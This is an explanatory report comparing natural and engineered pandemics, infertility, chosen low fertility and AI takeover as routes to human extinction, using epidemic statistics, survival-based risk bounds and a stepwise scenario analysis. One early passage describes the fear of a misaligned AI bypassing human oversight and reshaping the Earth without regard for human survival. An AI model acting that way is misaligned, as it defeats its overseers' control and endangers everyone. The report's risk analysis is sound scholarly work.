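# Pandemics, infertility and advanced AI compared as routes to human extinction

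## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Scholars who study it divide its possible causes into natural ones, such as asteroid impacts and very large volcanic eruptions, and human-made ones, such as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI). In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Some writers think this ranks AI too high. They believe humanity is more likely to decline through disease or a failure to reproduce than through machines taking control.

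Elon Musk is the best-known proponent of the reproductive version. In June 2022, he ranked low birth rates first among his worries and called them a bigger risk than AI taking over the world, according to Republic World's *Elon Musk ranks low birth rate first among his biggest worries* (2022). The British site JOE quoted him as saying that the birth rate "might be the single biggest threat to the future of human civilization", and reported that he named AI going wrong and religious extremism as the other two threats. In Scientific American, the palaeontologist Henry Gee argued that humanity is doomed and gave more biological reasons: humans have unusually little genetic variation, and the quality of their sperm has fallen.

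Martin Rees, the British astronomer who co-founded Cambridge University's centre for existential risk, was "very skeptical" of AI takeover on the podcast Keen On America. He thought biological threats and the collapse of electricity and internet networks were the greater technological dangers in the near future. He had nonetheless signed the 2023 statement, which is consistent with this view because one can rank AI below disease and still count it among the risks.

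Recent population figures have strengthened the reproductive version of the claim. Demographers measure fertility with the total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at current birth rates. Replacement level, the rate at which each generation is as large as the last, is a little above 2. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate?* (2026) reported an analysis that found the world as a whole has probably fallen below that level for the first time. In *Humanity Is No Longer Replacing Itself, and No Market Will Fix It*, the economist Fernández-Villaverde (2026) wrote that the decline is mainly in low- and middle-income countries and blamed modern life for making it easier to remain childless and harder to have a third child.

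Whether the claim is true depends on what "decline" means. If it means a smaller population, the claim is already close to certain. The economists Geruso and Spears (2023) expect the number of humans to start shrinking within the lifetime of children now alive, even without a plague, because of birth rates that are already normal for most people. Nobody has a forecast of that quality for AI. But a world of two billion people would be far from extinction, and the people who worry about AI are worried about extinction or something they consider nearly as bad. The claim is interesting and open to dispute only if it concerns how humanity might end.

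### Four routes and a fifth

Put that way, the claim bundles together four routes to extinction, and evidence about one of them rarely carries over to the next.

A natural pandemic is a worldwide outbreak of a pathogen that nobody designed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, nonetheless classes natural pandemics as threats linked to human activity, because contact among people and between people and their environment does so much to spread them. An engineered pandemic is caused by a pathogen that people have deliberately modified or made. Death tolls from the many natural pandemics in history can serve as a guide, but no comparable set of cases exists for pathogens designed to do harm.

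Infertility is the biological inability to have children, but doctors use a looser test. The World Health Organization's definition, as The New Daily (2023) quoted it, is a failure to achieve pregnancy after 12 months or more of regular unprotected sex. Roughly one adult in six meets this definition at some point in life (17.8 per cent in high-income countries and 16.5 per cent elsewhere). Many of these people go on to have children, so the figure does not measure how many people can never have them. The WHO did not analyse whether the rate was rising or falling.

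Low fertility is different from infertility. To a demographer, it means few births per woman, whatever the reason. A country of perfectly healthy couples who each want one child has very low fertility but no infertility. Most of the present argument about birth rates concerns low fertility by choice, but the two are easy to confuse because falling sperm counts and falling birth rates often appear in the same article.

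This report compares these four with AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of humanity's future against human wishes. "Advanced AI" here means systems that match or surpass people at most intellectual work and can carry out long tasks on their own. In late 2026 the leading models often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Methods for aligning and monitoring them remain imperfect. The fear is that a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, might bypass human oversight and remake the Earth's environment without regard for human survival. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that many research leaders consider such outcomes highly unlikely.

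### Two ways for a species to end

The number of people alive next year equals the number alive now, plus births, minus deaths. The population can reach zero only if something kills everyone, or if births stop and the people still alive die of old age.

Deaths and failed reproduction could together cause extinction if a catastrophe left survivors too few or too scattered to sustain a population. Biologists use the term minimum viable population for the smallest group likely to survive and reproduce over the long term. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would still have to eliminate virtually all humans across the whole range of environments they inhabit, and leave the remainder unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

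A disease that infected all of the world's roughly eight billion people and killed 99.9 per cent of them would leave eight million survivors, more than the population of Denmark. Sterility would have to be just as widespread to cause extinction. If an infection left 99.9 per cent of people unable to have children, about eight million would escape it, and the young among them could found the next generation. ÓhÉigeartaigh therefore argues that a natural disease could cause extinction by either path only if it reached nearly everyone and killed or sterilised an extremely high proportion of them.

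The most extreme case of infertility is a world in which all births stop today. The anthropologist Michael Little considers it in Popular Science's *If people stopped having babies*. At first the decline is slow. Maternity wards close within a year and primary schools within about twelve, but adult life continues much as before. After about twenty years, no new workers enter the workforce. Little describes a time when there are too few young people to do essential work, and supplies of food, clean water and medicine begin to fail. He expects few people to be left after 70 or 80 years and probably nobody after 100. The outer limit is about 120 years, because the longest well-documented human life lasted 122.

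The last death would come roughly 120 years after births stopped, but the more important deadline comes at about 50 years, when the last girls born reach menopause. After that the species could not reproduce naturally, even though billions of people may still be alive and whatever caused the sterility may have gone. In practice, humanity would have somewhat less than 50 years to restore natural reproduction, because a woman's chance of conceiving drops steeply from her late thirties. Frozen eggs and embryos could extend the limit a little, since women well past menopause have carried donor-egg pregnancies to term. This would require working fertility clinics at a time when even the youngest doctors were in late middle age.

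Laboratories worldwide would have fifty years to focus on solving sudden infertility, whereas a fast and lethal pandemic might allow only months. This is a reason to rate sudden infertility as less dangerous than an equally widespread lethal disease, though the advantage disappears if the damage spreads unnoticed and people discover it late.

Low fertility by choice sets no such deadline. Births decline but do not stop, and each new cohort of young adults can still have more children than its parents did. Little attributes today's falling birth rates largely to choice. The low-fertility argument depends on whether later generations would actually choose to have more children.

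### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Writers on these subjects use three terms for very bad outcomes, and they do not always keep them apart.

Extinction is the strictest of these terms. Some forecasting studies relax it slightly by counting a fall below 5,000 people as extinction, which still means the death of all but one person in every 1.6 million.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent destruction of most of humanity's future potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard version of this definition in 2013. It includes a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and an AI takeover that leaves people alive but permanently without a say in what happens to them. Critics object that "potential" has no neutral meaning, because someone has to decide which futures count as desirable. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports the complaint that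 most people now living would probably not share Bostrom's picture of a good future.

There is no agreed definition of a global catastrophe. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković proposed counting any disaster that kills ten million people or costs ten trillion dollars. The Global Challenges Foundation, which funds research in this area, sets the threshold at the death of a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people. UnHerd (2021) estimated that Covid-19 had killed millions of people and cost tens of trillions of dollars by mid-2021, enough to meet Bostrom and Ćirković's definition but far short of the Foundation's.

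Suppose, for example, that a forecaster gives a 5 per cent chance, by 2100, to a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and a 2 per cent chance to an AI takeover that permanently ends human control. The first figure is for a global catastrophe and the second for an existential one. To turn them into extinction risks, we must multiply each by the chance that the event would go on to kill everybody. If one such pandemic in a thousand would do so, and half of all takeovers, then the extinction risk is 0.005 per cent from disease and 1 per cent from AI, which makes AI 200 times the greater danger. If the forecaster keeps the same starting figures but thinks only one takeover in a thousand would kill everybody, the AI risk drops to 0.002 per cent and disease is the greater danger. The ranking therefore depends on how likely each event is to lead to extinction, which published estimates often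 leave out.

Careful writers also confuse existential catastrophe with extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's much-quoted estimates are for existential catastrophe, but ÓhÉigeartaigh's review presents Ord's estimate for AI as a likelihood of extinction.

Monica Schoch-Spana and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security defined global catastrophic biological risks as events in which biological agents could lead to "sudden, extraordinary, widespread disaster" beyond the collective power of governments and the private sector to control (*Center for Health Security publishes first working definition of Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, 2017). The agents may emerge naturally, escape from a laboratory or be released deliberately, and the harm may fall on people, governments, economies or global security. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* (Yassif, Korol and Kane,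 2023) gives a shorter definition that emphasises the worst outcomes, covering biological events that could severely damage civilisation and potentially jeopardise its long-term survival. Neither definition requires extinction, so an estimate of global catastrophic biological risk is not an estimate of extinction by disease.

The 2017 definition also sets no minimum number of deaths. Schoch-Spana and colleagues allowed for a catastrophe without high fatality, and the discussion that accompanied their article gave the example of an organism or molecule that does widespread harm to human fertility. An infection that sterilised people on a global scale would be both a pandemic and an infertility crisis, so adding separate estimates for the two could count it twice. The definition covers only sudden disasters involving a biological agent, so it would exclude a slow loss of sperm quality from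 chemical pollution and any decline in births that people choose.

Milder versions of the link already exist. *Modeling the effects of pandemics on physiology-related fertility decline in society*, a 2026 simulation study, cites evidence that sexually transmitted infections such as HIV reduce the reproductive capacity of both men and women. Low fertility by choice may also slowly cause some biological infertility. In *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility*, Henneberg and Rühli (2026) argue that small families and low child mortality have changed the balance between new mutations and the natural selection that removes them, and that a few generations of this are enough to lower people's biological ability to have children. If they are right, low fertility by choice would be a risk amplifier, meaning something that is unlikely to cause extinction itself but makes other causes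 likelier or recovery harder.

### Yearly and century probabilities

Estimates also differ in the period they cover. Some give the chance of an event in any one year, others the chance over a century or by 2100. Converting between them takes one line of algebra. If the chance of disaster is p each year, the chance of getting through a year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through a hundred in a row is (1 − p) multiplied by itself a hundred times. The chance of at least one disaster in the century, P, is whatever remains:

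P = 1 − (1 − p)^100

To go the other way, take the hundredth root:

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/100)

A yearly chance of 1 per cent comes to 63 per cent over a century. Over an 80-year life it comes to 55 per cent, which supports UnHerd's remark that a terrible event with a 1 per cent yearly chance will probably happen in your lifetime. For small risks, multiplying the yearly chance by a hundred gives nearly the right figure for a century. A chance of 0.1 per cent a year comes to 9.5 per cent a century, and 0.01 per cent to just under 1 per cent. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an upper bound of 1 in 870,000 per year for extinction from causes unrelated to human activity, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. A 10 per cent risk over a century is equivalent to a steady yearly risk of about 1 in 950. For a forecast that runs to 2100, the calculation uses the number of years remaining instead of a hundred.

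All of this assumes that the risk is the same every year, which is a fair approximation for asteroids but a poor one for AI. AI changes from month to month, and the danger, if there is one, may be concentrated in the years when systems first become powerful enough to take control. If the same 10 per cent risk fell entirely within twenty years, the yearly risk during them would be about 1 in 190. The century total is the same in both cases, although they call for very different levels of urgency.

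Low fertility does not fit the formula because it is a trend, not an event with some chance of happening each year. Any extinction it led to would be centuries away, so a forecast that stops at 2100 will give a risk of practically zero, whether or not the long-run argument is sound.

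## What the historical record says about disease and extinction

No epidemic on record has come close to killing everyone, though several have killed a large share of the people they reached. The Black Death, the plague that crossed Europe in the mid-fourteenth century, killed 30 to 50 per cent of the continent's population, according to Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* Europe held perhaps a fifth of the world's people at the time, so the European deaths alone were roughly 6 to 10 per cent of humanity.

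ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Koch and colleagues that the epidemics European colonists brought to the Americas after 1492 killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population. Both the total death toll and the share due to disease are uncertain, because nobody had counted the population beforehand, and conquest, forced labour and hunger killed people alongside smallpox and measles.

The influenza of 1918 reached nearly the whole world and killed between 1 and 5 per cent of its people. Estimates of the death toll range from 17.4 million to 100 million, and estimates for ancient plagues are even less certain. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) puts the toll of the Antonine plague, which lasted from 165 to 180, at 7.5 million, or 3.7 per cent of the people then alive. The same share today would be about 283 million people.

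These numbers are terrible but a long way from extinction. If a pandemic did to the entire world what Koch and colleagues think happened in the Americas, 800 million people would survive. A second one just as bad would leave 80 million. It would take six in a row to bring humanity down to 8,000, which is still above the 5,000 that some forecasting studies count as extinction.

Populations recovered partly because people differ in their immune systems and in what they have caught before. In 1918 many older people escaped, probably because a similar virus in childhood had given them some protection. Amesh Adalja, an infectious disease physician at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that a pathogen could kill a great many people but would leave a resilient group behind. An epidemic also slows as people die or become immune, because each infected person meets fewer people who can still catch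 the disease.

The survivors had many children afterwards. Even so, Europe did not regain its pre-plague population until about the sixteenth century, partly because plague kept returning, and some peoples of the Americas never recovered. Premodern societies kept births above replacement level with little deliberate effort, but a society that stayed below that level would keep shrinking after an epidemic ended. Low fertility could amplify risk in this way, although survivors of a catastrophe might well choose to have larger families.

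### How often large epidemics occur

To turn a list of past epidemics into a probability, statisticians fit a curve to their sizes and read off how often an epidemic of a given size should occur. Much depends on the curve's tail, which describes the rarest and largest events. Human height has a thin tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as the average person, but epidemic sizes have a much fatter one. In Cirillo and Taleb's collection of 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people, the median toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million.

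Cirillo and Taleb concluded that the tail follows a power law, in which the chance of an epidemic killing more than x people falls in proportion to

x^(−1/ξ)

where ξ (the Greek letter xi) measures how fat the tail is. They estimated it at 1.62. An epidemic ten times as deadly is then only about four times as rare. When ξ is above 1 the curve has no finite average, which makes no sense for deaths, because a disease cannot kill more people than exist. Cirillo and Taleb therefore transformed the data so that the curve stops at the size of the world population. For epidemics with more than about 200,000 deaths, this gave an expected toll of 20.1 million, against an average of 13.9 million in the records. They took the result as a sign of a potentially existential risk.

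The physicist Álvaro Corral doubted that 72 data points could support conclusions as strong as Cirillo and Taleb's. In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), he fitted the same data with a log-normal curve, which also allows very large epidemics but has a finite average and a tail that eventually drops faster than a power law's. He then drew 72 artificial epidemics from this curve and ran Cirillo and Taleb's tests on them, with results much like those for the real epidemics. A power law was adequate only for the 21 largest real epidemics, those with more than about 350,000 deaths. The two curves nearly coincide across most of the recorded range but diverge for larger epidemics, including any large enough to cause extinction.

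Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) assembled the largest data set for *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*. It covers 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 had known durations and death tolls. They left out later epidemics because modern treatment had changed how epidemics end. They measured intensity as deaths per year as a share of world population. Intensity also followed a power law, but the number of epidemics starting each year varied ninefold over the centuries, so they allowed that rate to change over time. At the rate of the last twenty years in their data, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza should occur about once in 400 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they considered plausible given recent environmental change, the interval would drop to 127 years.

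These figures are useful for planning hospitals. In a conference abstract the same year, Marani and colleagues extrapolated to far deadlier pandemics. They estimated that, if a vaccine or treatment took a year to arrive, a pandemic killing most of the world's population would recur in less than 12,000 years on average, which is a chance of at least 0.8 per cent a century. But the most extreme event in their data, the 1918 influenza, killed about 0.57 per cent of humanity a year. An event that killed half of humanity within a year would be nearly ninety times as intense.

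The curve is unreliable when extended to extinction. Killing everyone in a year is twice as intense as killing half, but a power law of this shape makes it only about 1.6 times as rare, or roughly once in 20,000 years. Marani and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Humanity is at least 200,000 years old, and a species that faced this risk throughout would have had less than 1 chance in 20,000 of surviving that long. Prehistoric people lived too far apart for the comparison to be exact. Still, the curve was fitted to epidemics that killed less than 1 per cent of people a year, so it does not account for remote islands, natural resistance or a disease running out of hosts, which determine whether anybody survives.

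Simulation avoids some of this. In *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) modelled how respiratory viruses spread through the world's population, including the effects of travel, vaccines and other countermeasures, and simulated the coming year 100,000 times. In their results, a once-in-a-century pandemic kills at least 68 million people, and a once-in-a-thousand-years pandemic kills at least 220 million, or 2.8 per cent of humanity. The tenfold rarer event is thus about three times as deadly, whereas on Marani's curve it would be about 25 times as intense. The two studies measure different things, but the gap is still a reason not to trust either for extremely rare pandemics. Madhav and colleagues also warn that in a massive pandemic, governments might respond far more forcefully than the model assumes, or society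 might collapse. In the published version of the study, they add that they left out deliberate releases, laboratory accidents and pathogens unknown to science, and call their results a lower bound.

### Species that disease helped to destroy

No human extinction exists to study, so the next best evidence comes from other species. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a count by Smith and colleagues in which infectious disease contributed to 3.7 per cent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. *Wildlife Mortality Investigation and Disease Research* describes an earlier count by Smith and colleagues that linked disease to 25 of 724 extinctions, though biologists had documented few of these cases well.

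The true share could be higher. MacPhee and Greenwood (2013), in *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction*, reviewed the known cases and concluded that biologists may have underestimated the role of disease. *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions* points out that disease is easy to miss when it acts together with other pressures. The 3.7 per cent figure is a share of the species that died out, and the chance that a disease will exterminate a given species is far smaller.

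A virulent disease usually dies out before it can kill off its host species, because infected animals die faster than they can pass it on. *Pathogens and planetary change*, another review, gives the example of the saiga, an antelope of the Central Asian steppe that survived two mass die-offs from disease. In 2015, a normally harmless bacterium killed 60 per cent of the world's saiga during a spell of warm, humid weather. Two years later, a virus from livestock killed 80 per cent of those in Mongolia.

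The exceptions tend to be species confined to small areas. Two kinds of rat lived only on Christmas Island, in the Indian Ocean, and both disappeared within about a decade of black rats arriving by ship around 1900. The black rats probably brought a blood parasite that the native rats had never met. Adalja named one of the native species, Maclear's rat, as the only mammal that an infectious disease may have wiped out. *One Health, emerging infectious diseases and wildlife* reports that the first extinction biologists firmly attributed to disease was that of a Polynesian tree snail, whose last population died of a parasitic infection. The same review attributes the loss of about a third of Hawaii's honeycreepers, small forest birds found only there, to infection.

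The amphibian chytrid fungus has harmed species on continents as well as islands. It infects the skin, through which frogs and salamanders take in water and salts, and in vulnerable species it eventually stops the heart. People have spread it around the world through the trade in live animals. Biologists blame it for declines in hundreds of species and for dozens of probable extinctions, many of them of frogs confined to a few mountain streams. It is so destructive because it can keep infecting a vulnerable species that has already become rare. Some amphibians carry it without falling seriously ill, and it can survive for a time in water.

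Humans have some of the same weaknesses. We travel constantly between continents, we have no immunity to a truly new pathogen, and some human diseases persist in animals that we could not clear of infection. But there are eight billion of us living in nearly every habitat on land, and we can work out what is killing us and avoid it. "We are not helpless like the Christmas Island rat," Adalja said. The animal evidence suggests that a human equivalent of chytrid is very unlikely, but it is less reassuring about a pathogen that adds to the damage from another disaster. ÓhÉigeartaigh considers this the plausible way for a natural pandemic to contribute to human extinction.

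### The argument from survival

Another approach is to estimate extinction risk from how long humanity has survived, rather than from individual diseases. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses this approach to put an upper limit on the risk from all natural causes combined, including unknown ones.

If the yearly risk from natural causes, p, stays the same throughout, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − p)^t, which for small p is almost exactly

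e^(−pt)

If the yearly risk of extinction were 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be e^(−20), or about 1 in 500 million. Our species has lasted at least that long, so a risk this high is almost impossible to believe. If the yearly risk were 1 in 87,000, the chance would be about 10 per cent, which is unlikely but plausible. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used this 10 per cent level to set an upper bound that deserves modest confidence. For near certainty, they used the yearly risk at which our survival would have had a one-in-a-million chance.

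A longer record gives a tighter bound. The genus *Homo*, which includes our species and close relatives such as *Homo erectus*, is about two million years old. The figure of 1 in 870,000 is the yearly risk at which the chance of surviving that long is again about 10 per cent. The exponent is 2,000,000 ÷ 870,000, or about 2.3, and e^(−2.3) is about 0.1.

| Survival counted | Yearly bound, modest confidence | Per century | Yearly bound, near certainty | Per century |
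|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (*Homo sapiens*) | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 870 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 140 |
| 315,000 years (*Homo sapiens*, older fossils) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 1,370 | 1 in 23,000 | 1 in 230 |
| 2 million years (genus *Homo*) | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 140,000 | 1 in 1,400 |

These numbers are upper bounds, so the true risk could be far lower, and natural disease accounts for only part of it. The 10 per cent is the chance that we would have survived if the risk were as high as the bound, not the chance that the risk is that high. Calculating a probability for the risk itself requires a prior belief about it. Someone who began by thinking every value of p equally plausible would end up 90 per cent sure that the true value lies below the bound, and someone who had expected a low risk would be surer.

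As a rough check, published extinction rates for mammals from fossils go up to 1.8 per million species per year, or about 1 in 560,000 per year for a single species. That is well below the bounds based on *Homo sapiens* alone, but slightly above the strictest bound of 1 in 870,000. The strictest bound also treats the survival of our whole genus as our own, even though every other species in it has died out. The bound of 1 in 87,000 is therefore safer to rely on.

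### Lucky survivors and a changed world

Humanity's survival so far does not show that the risk of extinction was low. Only a species that survived can look back over its history, so its record will look safe however dangerous the past was.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues replied with a model in which a species must reach some further stage, such as language or science, before it can study its own past. If the risk of extinction were 1 in 1,000 a year and this stage took a million years to reach on average, nearly every species would die out first. The few survivors would have reached it unusually early, typically after about 1,000 years, so they would look back on a short history. Human history is at least 200,000 years long, which is still evidence against a high risk. In this version of the model, allowing for the bias raises the upper bound on the risk by at most a factor of about two.

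The reply fails if science always takes about 200,000 years to develop. Then every species able to ask the question would have a long record of survival and could learn nothing from its length. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible because signs of modern behaviour appeared in parts of Africa more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the timing of science could have been very different. This seems right to me for asteroids.

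The risk from disease is harder to judge from the historical record, because it has changed. Manheim (2018) argued in *Questioning Estimates of Natural Pandemic Risk* that very large natural pandemics are more uncertain than the record suggests, and that earlier analyses had neglected selection bias and the shifting causes of pandemics. For most of prehistory, people lived in small, scattered bands. A pathogen that killed a whole band would often have died with it and left no trace for archaeologists. Today, infected travellers could spread the same pathogen by aeroplane.

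ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a broader objection from the risk researcher Seth Baum, that the bound does not account for how old threats interact with the new fragilities of modern civilisation. A plague that left ports without workers could starve a modern city, but hunter-gatherers did not depend on power grids or on food from another continent. Their survival is therefore weak evidence that civilisation would survive, and somewhat weak evidence even about extinction, since few people now know how to live without civilisation.

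Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that modern travel could make natural disease more dangerous. But for it to pose a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, they point out, modern conditions must have multiplied the old risk by at least 14 on the loosest bound and 870 on the strictest. Such an increase is a lot to require, but it isn't absurd, because the number of people within reach of a single outbreak has grown more than a thousandfold. Medicine, a larger population and wider geographical spread lower the risk.

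Their formula can also cover only the period since the Americas came into regular contact with the rest of humanity, about five centuries ago. Surviving those five centuries excludes, at the 10 per cent level, only yearly extinction risks above about 1 in 220. A much lower estimate for natural pandemics today therefore also needs arguments from biology and geography. Those arguments are good, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause extinction mainly by itself.

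### Dangers without a track record

Humanity's long survival is no evidence that human-made risks are low, because our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens or AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues exclude such risks from their bound, but suspect that they are larger than the natural ones. They illustrate this with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war at between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in a thousand would end humanity, the extinction risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their loosest bound. This conclusion depends on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which is a guess.

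The same formula rules out little when the record is short. Genetic engineering dates from the early 1970s, and some fifty years without an extinction exclude only yearly risks above about 4.5 per cent. If AI systems that can work alone for a day or more have existed for two years, their record excludes only yearly risks above about two in three. Hardly anyone believes either risk is that high, so humanity's survival so far is almost no evidence of which is worse.

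## Scenario analysis of engineered pandemics

Engineered pandemics have no record of past cases to count, so analysts split the event into steps and estimate each one. To end the human species, a pandemic would have to meet six conditions:

1. A pathogen capable of it exists, either because nature produced it or because somebody managed to make it.
2. It gets into the human population, through natural contact, an accident or a deliberate release.
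3. It reaches almost everyone on Earth.
4. It kills or permanently disables nearly everyone it reaches.
5. Countermeasures fail, from quarantine to vaccines.
6. The survivors are too few or too scattered to recover.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, note that no disease today combines the worst known levels of spread, lethality and resistance to treatment, though each is found in some disease. Evolution seldom favours the combination, because killing quickly limits spread. The fear is that someone engineering a pathogen might get around this trade-off.

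The chance that all six conditions hold is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅ × p₆

where each p is the chance of one condition given that all the earlier ones hold. If every p is 10 per cent, the total is one in a million. At 30 per cent each it is about 1 in 1,400, and at 57 per cent each it is 1 in 30. Two people who disagree only moderately about each step can therefore end up tens of thousands of times apart.

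The words "given that all the earlier ones hold" are easy to forget, and leaving them out can make the estimate far too low. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that biology strongly favours attackers over defenders. If it does, each of the last four conditions has a 90 per cent chance of holding. If it doesn't, each has a 1 per cent chance. Each condition therefore has an average chance of about 10 per cent, and multiplying the four averages gives roughly 1 in 10,000. The correct answer is 0.1 × 0.9⁴, or 6.6 per cent, nearly 700 times higher. The four conditions share a cause, so if one holds, the others probably do too.

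Dependence can also lower the total. When a disease kills quickly and visibly, people stay apart out of fear, so high lethality may make it harder for the disease to reach everyone.

### How few survivors would be too few

The sixth condition depends on the minimum viable population. Small groups can die out by chance. If a group has only ten children, for example, there is a 1 in 512 chance that they are all the same sex. Small groups also become inbred. In an idealised population of N breeding adults, inbreeding rises by about 1/(2N) each generation. With 50 adults, that is 1 per cent a generation, or nearly 10 per cent after ten generations, compared with about 6 per cent for a child of first cousins. With 500 adults, it is only about 1 per cent after ten generations.

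The geneticist Ian Franklin used calculations of this kind in 1980 to propose a minimum of 50 breeding adults for the short term and 500 for the long term. Real groups need to be several times larger, because not everyone has children and some people have many more than others. Estimates of the minimum for long-term survival are in the thousands. If it is 7,000, a pandemic and the chaos that followed would have to kill more than 99.9999 per cent of humanity to leave too few survivors.

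A group below the minimum is in danger of dying out but may survive. In 1790 fewer than thirty people, mutineers from HMS *Bounty* and the Tahitians with them, settled on Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific. Early violence killed most of the men, but nearly 200 people lived there by 1856. Where survivors live also matters. Seven thousand people in one valley could rebuild a society, but the same number scattered in pairs across six continents might never find each other.

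Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite a 98 per cent population loss among the Western Abenaki of north-eastern North America after contact with Europeans. Even a 98 per cent loss worldwide would leave 160 million people alive.

Islands and isolated groups make the third condition especially hard to meet. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa closed its harbour to infected ships, and nobody there died of the influenza. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people. If the world had a hundred communities this isolated, and each had only a 5 per cent chance of escaping a pandemic, independent of the others, the chance that none escaped would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent.

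The fates of isolated populations may not be independent. A pathogen that survived for years outside the human body could outlast every quarantine. Many islands also depend on imported fuel and medicine, so isolation would cause other hardships even if it prevented infection. These hardships are much easier to survive than the disease, and islanders lived without imports for most of their history. Isolation is one of the best reasons to expect survivors, if warning comes early enough for people to isolate themselves.

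### Ord's argument and its critics

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30 over the coming century. He put the chance from natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000, mainly because humanity has survived natural disease for so long. The philosopher David Thorstad quotes the argument at length and disputes it in a blog post, *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (2023).

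Ord starts with the rapid progress in biotechnology. The cost of reading a genome fell ten-thousandfold from 2007, and Ord sees no law of nature that will stop such advances soon. Well-meaning scientists may cause an accident, since pathogens have escaped even from laboratories with the highest security rating. Governments are also a danger. The Soviet biological weapons programme employed 9,000 scientists at its height and had lethal accidents. There is no evidence that the programme tried to threaten all of humanity, but Ord suggests that a state could move towards doing so as a deterrent.

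The last part of the argument is that as techniques become cheaper and easier, more people can use them, which raises the chance that one of them wants to cause a catastrophe. Suppose that one capable person in ten million would try in a given year. The yearly chance of an attempt is then 1 in 100,000 if a hundred people have the ability, and nearly 10 per cent if a million do. Ord's main example of the motive is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 22 people with nerve agents in the 1990s and tried but failed to weaponise anthrax.

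An attempt would still have to get through several difficult steps to succeed. If a well-funded state has a 50 per cent chance at each of six steps and a small group has a 10 per cent chance, the state is 5⁶, or 15,625, times as likely to get through them all. Small groups would have to make over 15,000 times as many attempts to pose an equal danger. Wider access therefore matters most if it also makes the steps easier, as Ord expects.

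Thorstad accepts most of these facts but denies that they support anything like 1 in 30. The laboratory escapes show that research could start a pandemic on the scale of 1918, which is far from an existential catastrophe. The worst case modelled in a thousand-page report on such research, commissioned by the US government, was 80 million deaths. Thorstad also quotes a weapons expert's judgement that the Soviet programme never produced a weapon capable of changing the outcome of a battle. States that want a deterrent already have nuclear weapons, which, unlike a pandemic, they can aim at a particular enemy.

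Thorstad also says that Aum Shinrikyo did not seek to destroy humanity, but scholars disagree about this. Millett and Snyder-Beattie write that the cult wanted biological weapons expressly to cause human extinction, while ÓhÉigeartaigh describes its ambition as killing everyone except its own several thousand members. On ÓhÉigeartaigh's account, the cult did not want human extinction, and even complete success would have left a group close to the minimum viable population.

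One reader replied to Thorstad that today's evidence is a poor guide to what amateurs or governments could do in 2085, because the technology will have changed so much. Another answered that vaccines and protective equipment will improve too, so the net effect is unclear. A further objection was that a few papers and panels do not establish Thorstad's claim that most experts are deeply sceptical.

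Thorstad is right that Ord never shows how these facts lead to 1 in 30. They would all be just as true if the risk were 1 in 3,000. But the lack of support for Ord's estimate does not show that the risk is tiny, especially when the danger comes from technology that does not yet exist.

Another critic of *The Precipice* did estimate the probability of extinction from an engineered pandemic, by splitting it into five steps. The critic gave a 1 per cent chance that any pathogen could have the necessary properties, a 10 per cent chance that people could make it within a century if so, and a 20 per cent chance that somebody would then produce and release it. The critic also gave a 10 per cent chance that public health measures would fail in all major countries, and the same chance that medicine would fail to help in time. Multiplying these gives two in a million, more than 10,000 times lower than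 Ord's estimate. The critic warned readers not to take these figures too seriously.

A reader with a background in biosecurity thought "very likely impossible" was an oddly strong description of such a pathogen. Known diseases show what evolution has produced, which may be much less than what biology allows. The reader thought the critic's weakest claim was that hardly anyone would want such a weapon, since governments have built indiscriminate biological weapons, whether or not doing so made strategic sense.

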